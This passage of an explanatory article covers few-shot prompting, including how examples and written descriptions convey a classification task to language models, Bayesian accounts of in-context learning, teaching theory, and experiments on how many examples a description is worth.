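# Few-shot prompting with diverse and edge-case examples: when examples are enough to convey a task to a language model

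## Giving a language model a task by example

Few-shot prompting is a way to tell a language model what to do by showing it a few solved cases. A language model is a program that produces a likely continuation of a text, and the prompt is the text that the user supplies. A few-shot prompt contains a handful of examples, each an input paired with its correct output, followed by the query, which is the new input that the user wants the model to handle. The user may also add a description, which states the task in words. It can be an instruction, a definition, or an entry in a codebook (the rulebook that researchers write for people who label texts).

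A shop that wants to sort its incoming messages into refund requests and everything else could send a model this prompt:

```
Message: I want a refund, this broke after a day
Label: refund request

Message: Thanks, it arrived on time
Label: other

Message: The lamp never came, please send my money back
Label:
```

The first two messages are the examples and the third is the query. The model writes what most plausibly follows the last "Label:", which the shop hopes is "refund request". The prompt never states the task, though it could have done so in two lines: "Decide whether the customer is asking for money back. Answer 'refund request' or 'other'."

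Researchers often call an example a "demonstration", an "exemplar" or a "shot". A zero-shot prompt has no examples, a few-shot prompt has a handful, and a many-shot prompt has dozens to thousands. In each case, the model adapts to the task using only the contents of the prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). This is called in-context learning, and its effect lasts only while the examples stay in the prompt.

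### GPT-3 and the first few-shot prompts

Few-shot prompting took its present form in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights. Until then, developers mostly adapted a model to a task by fine-tuning, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, with a new set for each task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) instead specified the task in the prompt and left the weights unchanged.

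"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compared three settings. Zero-shot prompts contained a task description and no examples, and one-shot prompts contained a description and one example. Few-shot prompts contained up to as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100, and included a description only for some tasks. The examples were drawn at random from each benchmark's data, so they weren't selected for variety or difficulty.

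In the LAMBADA test, a model has to supply the last word of a passage. A bare passage doesn't indicate that exactly one word is missing, so the model also gives weight to longer continuations that are good English but wrong answers. Brown and colleagues recast the passages as fill-in-the-blank lines and put solved ones before the query. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% with several. With only one it scored 72.5%, worse than with none, and they suggested that a model may need several examples to recognise the pattern. The comparison is not quite clean, because the zero-shot prompts did not use the fill-in-the-blank format. Still, the examples conveyed that the answer should be a single word, which has little to do with understanding the passage.

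Examples also helped GPT-3 answer factual questions. They raised its score from 64.3% to 71.2% on TriviaQA and from 14.4% to 41.5% on WebQuestions. The examples contained answers to other questions, so they are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts. Brown and colleagues guessed that the WebQuestions questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike GPT-3's training data, and that GPT-3 adjusted to them from the examples.

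Researchers have long disagreed about whether this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from training. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) argues, at least for the cases it studies, that the examples locate a task the model has already learned. It also shows that zero-shot prompts could beat few-shot prompts on GPT-3 by a wide margin. If this account is right, two examples may be plenty for the shop, because the model has already seen refund requests in training and the prompt only has to point to them. Two examples may not be enough for a private convention, such as counting a request for store credit as a refund request, because the model could not have learned it in training.

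### What later models need from a prompt

GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and it often followed instructions poorly. Developers soon began training models specifically to follow instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets rephrased as written instructions, then tested it on kinds of task left out of this training. With no examples in its prompt, the resulting model, FLAN, beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on six datasets.

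OpenAI took a similar approach with InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written and on people's rankings of its outputs. Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still preferred them 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt meant to make it follow instructions better. So examples had helped GPT-3 partly by getting it to follow instructions at all, which InstructGPT learned to do in training.

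Examples can still help a model that has been trained to follow instructions. When Wei and colleagues added examples to the instructions for one such model, FLAN, its scores rose on every group of tasks, and most on tasks with large or complex outputs, such as translation. The examples also made the exact wording of the instruction matter less.

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, changed the advice again. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) says of the model it introduces that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and recommends describing the problem and the output format instead. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* is milder, recommending that users try without examples first and add a few if the output has to meet more complex requirements. Neither rule is safe for every task. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*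 (2025), the same DeepSeek model sorted Amazon reviews into five levels, and its accuracy rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. This is probably because the border between levels depends on the reviewers' rating habits, which the model can't work out from the task description alone.

By late 2026, OpenAI's own advice relies mainly on written instructions. The sample prompts in its guide *Using GPT-6.2* contain instructions but no input-output pairs. The exception is visual design, where the guide suggests a reference image for details that are "hard to describe in words". Recent models can still pick up an unusual task from examples when the instructions barely mention it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) used networks of points named after fruit, in which the correct answer was the point two steps to the right. The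 model was told only to complete the pattern and choose from a list of allowed answers. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra got more than 80% right after 32 examples.

### What an example can convey

An example carries several kinds of information, and a model may use some and ignore the rest. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separated four of these and altered each in turn, testing models from under a billion parameters up to GPT-3.

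- The output format. In the shop prompt every answer is a bare label after the word "Label:", with no greeting and no explanation. When Min and colleagues dropped the pairing and left only the inputs, or only the labels, scores fell to about the level of a prompt without examples, or lower.
- The set of allowed answers. The shop's two labels show that the choice lies between "refund request" and "other", in exactly those words. Putting random English words in their place cost 5 to 16 percentage points in models that had to generate the label.
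- The kind of input to expect, here short and informal messages from customers about an order. Swapping the inputs for unrelated sentences cost 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups.
- The rule that links input to output. This is what the shop cares about most. To test it, Min and colleagues kept the inputs and gave them labels at random.

A short description such as "Answer 'refund request' or 'other' and nothing else" can replace examples for specifying the output format and the allowed answers. It is also clearer than two examples, which leave open whether a third label exists. The kind of input is usually plain from the query itself. The rule for choosing an answer can be easy or very hard to put into words.

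A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* uses both instructions and examples to convey the task of labeling product reviews. The instructions fix the format (a single word) and the allowed answers (Positive, Negative or Neutral), but they don't cover reviews that mix praise and complaint. One of the three examples labels "Battery life is okay, but the ear pads feel cheap" as Neutral, so the prompt doesn't need a sentence explaining how to label mixed reviews.

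### Rare inputs and borderline inputs

The mixed review is an edge case, a term with two easily confused senses. Engineers use it for unusual conditions at the limits of what a system has to handle, such as a booking for 29 February. In text classification, it often means an input near the boundary between two answers.

The shop will receive both rare messages and borderline ones, and a message can be both. "Rückerstattung bitte", German for "refund please", may arrive only once a year, but anyone who reads German could label it easily. "This broke after a day, what can you do for me?" may arrive every morning, and two employees could still label it differently.

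Rare inputs and borderline inputs call for different examples. An example of a rare input shows how a settled rule applies to unfamiliar material. An example of a borderline input has to establish where the rule stops. Somebody must decide that first, and often nobody has. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) re-examined 442 answers that had been counted as model errors and judged 205 of them (46.4%) to be borderline, meaning that the text could plausibly be classified another way. The new labels differed from the dataset's original ones in 90 of the 205 borderline cases but in only 6 of the other 237, so a good part of the measured error was disagreement about the labels.

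Some texts stay ambiguous even under a well-developed codebook, according to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), and forcing them into a category can raise agreement between labellers while making the labels less valid. An example that gives such a text a firm label passes that labelling decision on to the model, so the quality of the prompt depends on whether the decision was sound.

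Two more terms describe a set of examples as a whole. Diversity is how much the examples differ from one another, and coverage is how much of what the queries require appears in at least one example. A diverse set can still have gaps in coverage. For instance, ten refund requests written in ten different styles don't cover requests for an exchange.

### Three separate questions

"Are examples enough?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

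Whether the examples single out one task depends on the examples and the tasks a user might plausibly mean, not on any particular model. A set of examples is ambiguous if it fits two or more plausible tasks equally well, and identifying if it fits the intended task and rules out the plausible alternatives. The shop's pair is ambiguous because a prompt for sorting complaints from thanks could contain the same two messages.

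Even examples that fit only one task don't help if the model relies instead on what it already associates with the labels. A model can also arrive at the intended task from ambiguous examples, because that task is the one people usually want. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model inferred the rule from the examples. Min and colleagues found that models could score well even when the examples had random labels.

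Examples can be enough to convey a task and still be a worse choice than a description, if one sentence about money back conveys it as well as twenty labelled messages. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) takes its title from the question of whether a description would do better. To answer it, researchers have to compare the examples with a good description, since a few-shot prompt's win over a zero-shot prompt may only reflect a careless description.

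Theory can prove, under stated assumptions, which sets of examples determine a task and how many are needed, but it does not establish what a real model will do with them. Controlled experiments change one feature of the prompt at a time to show what a model's answers depend on, though often in tasks simpler than real work. Benchmark comparisons measure how much examples raise or lower scores on established tests, including how far the gain shrinks in stronger models, but they seldom show which feature of the examples caused the change. Observation of practice shows what people with real tasks put into their prompts and which inputs give them trouble, but usually there is no second prompt for comparison.

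## Theory: which examples single out a task

The shop's ambiguous pair of examples fits at least three rules. The shop could want requests for money back, messages containing the word "refund", or complaints of any kind. A sensible guesser would consider both how common each kind of task is and how well it fits the examples. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine the two, and much of the theory of few-shot prompting assumes that a language model does something similar.

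### Inference over possible tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, by Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), develops this idea for models that have only learned to continue text. A training document usually keeps to one pattern. A short online biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. In their account, a model has to infer which pattern a document follows to predict the next word well, and it uses the same skill on a few-shot prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", a model that has inferred the pattern (names, then nationalities) continues with "Polish".

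Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible task once the examples are in:

```
P(task | examples)  ∝  P(task) × P(examples | task)
```

The prior probability, P(task), is how plausible the task was before the examples. The likelihood, P(examples | task), is how probable these examples would be if that were the task. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the products by their sum over all tasks turns them into probabilities.

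The model doesn't have to settle on one task. Its answer to the query is an average over all of them, weighted by their probabilities:

```
P(answer | query, examples)
    =  sum over tasks of  P(answer | query, task) × P(task | examples)
```

When several tasks fit the examples, the model's prior determines which one it infers. A model can therefore infer the intended task from ambiguous examples if its prior favors that task. In this account, a written description works by changing the prior.

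### The shop's three rules

Suppose the shop wants rule A below, and that the model gives the three rules these invented prior probabilities:

- Rule A, "asks for money back": 0.2
- Rule B, "contains the word refund": 0.5
- Rule C, "is a complaint": 0.3

Suppose also that each rule predicts the label in the prompt with probability 0.95, which leaves 0.05 for slips.

The message "I want a refund, this broke after a day" asks for money, contains the word "refund" and complains, so all three rules predict "refund request". "Thanks, it arrived on time" does none of these things, so all three predict "other". Each message multiplies all three probabilities by 0.95, so after rescaling they are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and twenty more messages like these would leave them unchanged.

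The shop now adds "What is your refund policy?" with the label "other". Rule B predicts the wrong label for this example. The products are 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 for A, 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for B and 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives probabilities of 0.38, 0.05 and 0.57. Rule B is now unlikely, but the most probable rule is now C, which is also wrong.

The next example is "Lovely shop, but please return my money", labelled "refund request". It contains neither a complaint nor the word "refund", so only A predicts the label. The probabilities become about 0.92, 0.01 and 0.07.

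The last two columns of the table show the probability of the answer "refund request" for two queries. One is the lamp message from the original prompt, "The lamp never came, please send my money back", which is a refund request. The other is "The lamp has a crack, I'm disappointed", for which the right answer is "other" because it doesn't ask for money.

| Examples in the prompt | A | B | C | Lamp never came | Lamp has a crack |
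|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary messages only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Policy question added | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Friendly request added too | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.12 |

With these priors, the shop's original prompt had about an even chance of producing the right answer. An edge case that rules out one misreading can make another more likely. The policy question fixes the answer about the missing lamp but makes the answer about the cracked lamp worse, because it moves probability from one wrong rule to both the right rule and another wrong one.

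### Where rival tasks disagree

An example changes the odds between A and a rival rule only if they predict different labels for it. In that case, it multiplies the odds in favor of the rule that predicted the label correctly by 0.95/0.05, or 19. An example is therefore informative only if plausible tasks disagree about its label, and its value depends on which rivals are still plausible.

This also explains why diversity helps. In everyday messages to a shop, people who want their money back tend to complain and to use the word "refund", so the three rules nearly always give the same result. A varied set is more likely to include a message that breaks this accidental correlation, but only if it varies in the right respect. Changing just the writing style does not make such a message more likely. *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Xiao, Zhao and Huang,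 2025) measures diversity by how dissimilar the inputs are after a separate program has turned them into lists of numbers. A set can score well on a measure like this without distinguishing any of the shop's rules from the others.

Scientists face a related problem when they choose an experiment. A standard measure is expected information gain, which Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use to choose questions and measurements in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. It is the uncertainty about the outcome, minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the true hypothesis were known. For an ordinary message the gain is zero. Under the shop's starting priors, it is 0.71 bits for the policy question and 0.49 for the friendly request, so somebody who didn't know the rule would do better to ask about the policy question. The shop does know the rule, and for it the friendly request is the better example.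 On its own, the friendly request raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.83, while the policy question raises it only to 0.38.

One old method for finding such examples comes from Patrick Winston, an AI researcher at MIT. *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* credits him with introducing the near miss in 1970. A near miss is a negative example so similar to a positive one that the small difference between them must be what matters. In the lecture *Learning*, Winston (2010) uses examples and near misses to build a model of an arch made of three blocks. A class recording from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrates the same system with lamps. Every lamp so far has been blue, and the system treats blue as acceptable but not required. Presenting an otherwise identical red lamp as a near miss can make blue a requirement.

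The shop could adapt its first example into a near miss: "I don't want a refund, but this broke after a day", labelled "other". The message contains "refund" and is a complaint, so it counts against both B and C, and this example alone raises A from 0.2 to 0.83.

### How few examples can be enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how many examples a helpful teacher needs when the labels contain no errors. They start from a fixed collection of possible rules. A teaching sequence for one rule is a list of labelled examples that no other rule in the collection fits, which is the exact version of an identifying example set. The teaching dimension is the length of the shortest such list for whichever rule needs the most examples:

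```
teaching dimension  =  max over rules r of
                       (length of the shortest teaching sequence for r)
```

The definition requires that every learner who discards the rules that contradict the examples ends up with the right rule. This prevents the teacher and learner from agreeing in advance on a code in which the choice of examples identifies the rule. The teacher also doesn't need to know how the learner works.

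Finding the shortest list of examples is what computer scientists call the minimum set cover problem. Each candidate example "covers" the rivals it rules out, and the chosen examples must together cover all of them. In the shop's case, the policy question covers only B, but the friendly request covers both B and C, so that one example is enough if the labels are error-free.

Some rules take far more examples to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe a collection in which one rule labels every input positive, and each of the others makes an exception for a single input. To teach the rule with no exceptions, the teacher has to show every input, because each example rules out only one other rule. If that rule is removed from the collection, each remaining rule can be taught with one example, its exception. Similarly, if the shop counts every request for money back, including those for sale items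 and gift cards, it would need an example to rule out each exception that a model might plausibly infer, whereas the words "with no exceptions" would rule them all out.

Chosen examples can also teach much more than random ones. In the slides for *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, Zhu (2012) compares the two for a rule with a single cut-off. With n random examples, the learner's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, while a teacher needs only two examples. If the shop reviews every order above £50 by hand, it can show an order for £49.99 marked "no review" and one for £50.01 marked "review". These borderline cases work only because the learner already knows that the rule is a cut-off on price.

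Choosing the examples gives a teacher a similar advantage when the inputs that matter are rare. If one message in fifty distinguishes rule A from rule B, a random sample of fifty messages will contain no such message about 36% of the time, but a teacher can include one deliberately. The GPT-3 tests drew their examples at random, so they probably understate what well-chosen examples can do.

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who has modelled human concept learning with Bayes' rule, added that people infer more from examples when they think someone chose them to illustrate a concept. Suppose the shop shows three complaints, all about lamps, and lamps account for a tenth of all complaints. If the shop labelled whatever arrived, the labels fit "complaints about lamps" and "complaints about anything" equally well. If it picked the messages to illustrate what it wants, three lamp complaints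 would be a one-in-a-thousand coincidence under the broader rule, so the examples favour the narrower rule by a factor of 1,000. A learner who reasons this way learns more from carefully chosen examples, but will draw false conclusions when a user pastes in the first three messages they found.

### Evidence about which inputs are normal

So far only the labels have counted as evidence about A, B and C, but in Xie and colleagues' formula the likelihood covers the whole example, including the input. They proved that, under certain conditions, longer examples reduce the error even when the examples can't fully separate the intended task from the alternatives. Much of the evidence in the inputs is useful. For example, a few messages about parcels and lamps suggest customer service before the model has seen any labels. This may partly explain why randomly labelled examples could still work in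 Min and colleagues' experiments.

But the same inference can go wrong when the examples are unusual. Suppose a rule D, "mixes praise with a request", has a prior probability of 0.01, against 0.2 for A. Both rules predict "refund request" for the friendly request, but such messages make up 1% of the inputs expected under A and 20% under D. Each friendly request in the prompt therefore multiplies the odds of D against A by 20. After one, the two rules are equally probable, and after two, D is 20 times as probable as A. A prompt made up entirely of edge cases favours tasks in which those cases are normal.

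This makes the ordinary examples useful. "I want a refund, this broke after a day" can't separate A from B or C, but it is strong evidence against D, which predicts "other". Experiments are needed to measure how much unusual examples harm the performance of real models.

### How closely real models follow the calculation

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer under the intended task. The proof rests on several assumptions:

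- A hidden Markov model generated the training text. This is a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a word from each.
- The language model has learned the distribution of that text perfectly.
- The intended task is among those in the training text.
- Each example carries more evidence about the task than the prompt's unnatural layout takes away. Ordinary text seldom jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such jumps can mislead the model.

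Real text and real models don't meet the first two conditions, and *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. The third condition matters most to the shop. When Xie and colleagues trained small models on an artificial language with five hidden patterns, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. But the model they tested on patterns absent from training failed to learn from its examples. A model might likewise fail to learn a private convention, such as the one about store credit, unless it can build the convention out of ideas it already has.

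The simulations also produced effects that the theory doesn't predict. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. In some set-ups, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. GPT-3 showed a similar dip with a single example on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suspect that the prompt's unfamiliar layout interferes with the model's predictions at first.

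The effect of order is a problem for the Bayesian account, because the shop's calculation gives the same result whichever message comes first. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested a related requirement in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* Suppose a model has seen 50 flips of a biased coin and has to predict another flip. It could predict immediately, or it could first generate more flips and take them into account. The generated flips contain no new information, so averaged over many attempts, they shouldn't change the prediction. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

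Falck and colleagues ran the test on Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models. With coin flips, most models passed when they invented 25 flips, though GPT-4 often didn't, and failures were more common at 100 flips. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up patient records that paired a symptom with a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Their results rule out an exact match with Bayesian inference, but they are weaker evidence about few-shot labelling, where the model gives one answer and doesn't build on data it has invented.

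In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that order changes a model's predictions and measure how far those predictions depart from ideal Bayesian ones. They gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 symbols and compared the models' slightly smoothed predictions for the next symbol with the ideal ones. The extra error was 0.011 to 0.020 bits with two possible symbols and 0.022 to 0.039 bits with four. For scale, a fair coin flip carries one bit. They also proved that averaging a model's predictions over different orders of the same examples does at least as well, on average, as using one order picked at random.

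The prior may be a bigger weakness. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models updated on coin flips in a broadly Bayesian way, and that their errors came mainly from poor starting beliefs about the coin. For a real task, a user doesn't know a model's priors for rules like A, B and C. The shop can use the theory to see which messages would separate the rules, but without those priors it can't calculate how many of them a particular model needs.

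Newer models can also do the calculation explicitly. Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave models the prior probabilities, the details of each laboratory test and the results so far. Without reasoning, the models stated probabilities that were far from correct, although the more recent models often picked the right protein as the most likely. With reasoning switched on, the recent models' probabilities were almost exactly right when the problem had an exact formula. However, these prompts listed all the hypotheses, while a few-shot prompt leaves the model to think of the possible tasks itself.

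### More examples, different instructions

Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, carried the Bayesian account over to prompts that combine examples with a template, by which they mean an instruction. They assume that any two tasks produce different distributions of examples, so that enough random examples will tell them apart. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they proved that the following holds with high probability once the number of examples, N, is large enough:

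```
| P(answer | prompt) − P(answer | query, true task) |  ≤  β × exp(−αN)
```

Here α and β are positive constants. The gap between the model's answer and the answer under the true task shrinks exponentially as examples are added, and so does the effect of any change to the instruction. This holds even if the instruction is missing, or wrong in the same way throughout. With enough sums as examples, the instruction "subtract the two numbers" has almost no effect on the answer. A real model has an extra error term for how far it is from the ideal predictor, and the proof doesn't show that more examples reduce it.

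The theorem doesn't give a required size for N, since α and β depend on the tasks. For example, rules A, B and C give the shop's ordinary messages identical labels, so adding more such messages doesn't help single out A, however many the user adds.

Tong and colleagues illustrate the same problem with cities. "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" fits both capitals and largest cities, so the answer for the USA could be Washington or New York. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rules out capitals. They tested two Qwen models on matching countries to sports and companies to people, using examples that pointed clearly to one rule or examples that fitted several. With eight clear examples, the models scored 56% and 60% on sports, against 16% and 20% with ambiguous ones. On people, they scored 99% and 85%, against 82% and 65%. The clear and ambiguous examples also contained different answers, so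 ambiguity may not explain the whole gap.

The proof of exponential decay doesn't cover prompts in which every example has a different wrong instruction. For these, Tong and colleagues derived only an upper limit on the instructions' influence. This limit stays above zero however many examples there are, so the influence could persist, but the limit doesn't prove that it does. They therefore measured the influence in a large Qwen3 model, using three-digit sums and up to 50 examples. When a multiplication sign replaced every plus sign, the sign's influence on the answer started high and faded as examples were added. When the wrong sign varied randomly between examples, its influence grew.

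## Theory and measurement: how many examples a written description is worth

Tong and colleagues' proof concerns prompts with so many examples that the instruction hardly matters. Most prompts are much shorter, and in a short prompt a good description may contribute more than all the examples together. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong measure a description's contribution as the number of extra examples that would reduce the error by the same amount.

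Suppose a prompt with a description and four examples does as well on the shop's messages as a prompt with 20 examples and no description. The description is then worth 16 examples. Statisticians call such a figure an effective sample size:

```
effective sample size  =  n* − n
```

Here n is the number of examples that accompany the description, and n* is the number that would give the same error without it. The description's value can change as n grows, and it is negative if the description increases the error. It also depends on the model, because n* comes from that model's results without the description.

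### Specificity and reliability

In the Bayesian account, a description changes the prior, and Nguyen and colleagues characterise the change by two properties, specificity and reliability. Specificity is how little uncertainty the description leaves if it concerns the right task. A full page of returns policy is much more specific than "Sort these messages sensibly". Reliability, written p, is the probability that the description concerns the right task. Last year's policy page may be very specific but unreliable because it is out of date.

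```
prior with the description
    =  p × (prior if the description is right)  +  (1 − p) × (prior without it)
```

Nobody can measure either property from an English sentence, so they developed the theory for linear regression, where both have exact values. For example, the shop might want to predict how late a parcel will be from five measurements, such as its size and the distance it travels. The prediction is the sum of the measurements, each multiplied by a coefficient. The task is the list of coefficients, and d is their number, here five. An example is one past parcel with its measurements and its delay, and a description suggests a value for each coefficient.

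If the description is right, the true coefficients scatter around the suggested values with standard deviation τ, and the specificity is c = 1/τ², so suggestions that are typically off by 0.1 have a specificity of 100. The random measurements and the noise in the delays both have a variance of 1. Each example therefore adds, on average, one unit of precision about each coefficient, which means c is in units of examples.

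### Why a reliable description is worth c + d + 1 examples

If a description is certainly right and little is known about the coefficients without it, each of the d values it suggests has an average squared error of 1/c. The description alone therefore leaves a total error of d/c.

Now take t examples and no description. If the examples informed every coefficient equally well, the error would be d/t, and the description would be worth c examples. But random parcels don't spread their information evenly. Some combinations of coefficients remain poorly measured, and with fewer than d examples some remain completely open. A standard result for random inputs puts the error at d/(t − d − 1) once t is greater than d + 1. Setting the two errors equal gives the value of the description:

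```
d / c  =  d / (t − d − 1)      so      t  =  c + d + 1
```

With five coefficients and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 examples. The exact figure is 105.9 if the coefficients have a prior variance of 10, as they do for all the five-coefficient figures here. The formula is less accurate for a vague description with c = 1, giving 7 where the exact figure is 5.9.

The extra d + 1 examples are needed to get past the stage where some combinations are still nearly open. A prompt that already has 100 examples is past that stage, so the same description is then worth another 103 examples, and its value settles just below c.

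All this assumes that the description covers every coefficient. Leaving one of the five unspecified cuts the description's initial value from 106 examples to 4.6, because the error from that coefficient is much larger than the rest. Examples then reduce that error, and after 100 of them the description is worth another 68.5 examples. A shop whose instructions are exact about everything except gift cards might likewise gain a lot from a few gift-card examples.

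### A description that may be wrong

Suppose the description has a 10% chance of being about some other task, but gives the exact value of every coefficient when it is about the right one. Let V be the variance of a coefficient. With no examples to check the description against, the best prediction multiplies each suggested value by 0.9, a compromise between trusting the value and ignoring it.

When the description is right, the compromise is off by a tenth of the coefficient, for an average squared error of 0.01V. When it is wrong, the error is V from the unknown coefficient plus 0.81V from the misleading suggestion. The average is 0.9 × 0.01V + 0.1 × 1.81V = 0.19V, or (1 − p²)V in general. Extra detail cannot bring the error below this, and nearly all of it comes from the one case in ten where the description is wrong.

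A few examples can match that. When little is known beforehand, each of the first five examples removes about a fifth of the error, so removing 81% of it takes about 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 examples, which is p²d. With a variance of 10, the exact cap is 4.7, so a 10% doubt reduces a description's value from 106 examples to fewer than five. Raising c from 1 to 100 multiplies the value of a reliable description by about 18, but raises the value of a doubtful one only from 4.1 to 4.7 examples.

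Nguyen and colleagues show that some cap also exists for priors of other shapes. But the formula p²d is specific to this kind of regression and to squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, so a shop that counts mislabelled messages shouldn't expect the same figure.

Examples restore much of the lost value because they show whether the description fits. The recovery starts slowly. The doubtful description is worth 4.6 examples when the prompt already has three, 6.7 when it has five, 18.5 when it has eight and 83.5 when it has 100. A vague but reliable description can also start at 4.7 examples. It has no hidden detail for the examples to confirm, so its value falls as more are added.

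| Description of a five-coefficient task | Worth with no examples | Worth after 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly right, c = 100 | 106 | 103 |
| Certainly right, c = 100, one coefficient left open | 4.6 | 68.5 |
| 90% likely to be right, c = 100 | 4.7 | 83.5 |
| Certainly right but vague, c ≈ 0.52 | 4.7 | 0.45 |

It therefore helps to add examples to an instruction that may be wrong. If the shop isn't sure that its policy page is current, a few recently labelled messages let the model check the page against them.

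Small networks trained from scratch on this regression task came close to the ideal values. With c = 10 and reliable descriptions, a description was worth 14.3 examples to the networks, compared with an ideal of 16.1. But networks trained on data where 10% of the descriptions were wrong still discounted descriptions when every one in the test was right, and got only 60% of the available value.

### Six language models guess a number

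Language models don't train on such tasks, so Nguyen and colleagues stated the specificity in the prompt and checked whether the models used it. Each of 200 tasks had a hidden average. The prompt listed a few numbers scattered around it with a standard deviation of 60 and asked for the next number. Answers closer to the hidden average were better. The description was one sentence giving the distribution that the hidden average came from, for instance a bell curve centred on 510 with a standard deviation of 30.

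The ideal answer is a weighted average:

```
ideal answer  =  (c × described mean  +  n × average of the examples) / (c + n)
```

Here c is 60² divided by the square of the standard deviation given in the description, so a standard deviation of 10 gives c = 36. If the description gives 510 with a standard deviation of 10, and four examples average 550, the ideal answer is (36 × 510 + 4 × 550)/40 = 514. The examples vary only in their output, so the extra d + 1 disappears and the description is worth about c examples. On these tasks, the median ideal figure for c = 36 was 34.6 across prompts with one, two and four examples.

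In a further test, the prompt included a warning that the description had a 10% chance of being wrong, in which case the average could be any whole number from 100 to 999. To match that rate, each task appeared once with a correct description and once with a wrong one, and the correct one counted nine times as much. The description's ideal value fell from 34.6 examples to 5.0.

| Model | c = 36, no reasoning | c = 36, reasoning | 10% doubt, no reasoning | 10% doubt, reasoning |
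|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 34.6 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10 | 35 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8 | 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.5 | undefined | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.7 | undefined | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | not tested | 28 | not tested | 3.2 |

Without reasoning, every model got less than a third of the value of the very specific description. The models had the information but gave too much weight to the few examples. Opus 4.6's typical error rose from 13.6 to 18.9 when the prompt had two examples instead of one, while the ideal predictor's stayed near 9.

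With reasoning, four of the six models had almost exactly the ideal error, including Qwen3.5 9B. Without a description, Qwen's error levelled off above that level, so no number of examples could match the description, and the description's value in examples is undefined. The same happened with gpt-oss-20b, which also made arithmetic mistakes. The comparison is cleanest for Opus 4.6, because its two runs differed only in the reasoning setting. Filbry and colleagues found a similar improvement when models could reason and run code, which Nguyen and colleagues' models could not do.

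A model could have scored well by copying the described mean, which is very accurate at c = 36. A control prompt tested for this by giving the same means with a stated standard deviation of 30 instead of 10. The ideal value fell to 13.7 examples, and the three models that had scored 35 fell to between 11 and 14, so they were using the stated standard deviation.

The 10% doubt about the description tested whether the models would check it against the examples. The description would be worth 5.0 examples to an ideal predictor, but only 0.3 to one that used both the description and the examples yet stayed 90% confident in the description whatever the examples showed. Nearly all of the ideal predictor's gain therefore comes from noticing when the examples contradict the description. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6 did this with reasoning but mostly failed to without it.

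### Descriptions in ordinary words

Real instructions rarely include a standard deviation, so a second experiment used notes in plain words, for a task much like the shop's. Each message contained six facts, such as whether it requested a payment or concerned travel. A hidden rule used two of these facts and sent a message to folder A only if both had the required values, which makes 60 possible rules. Given a prompt that described this family of rules, the model had to estimate the probability that each new message belonged in A.

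A broad note named one of the two facts, which narrowed the possible rules from 60 to 20. Without any sorted messages, this note was worth nothing because it didn't change the prediction. For any given message, a quarter of the 20 rules give A, the same share as among all 60.

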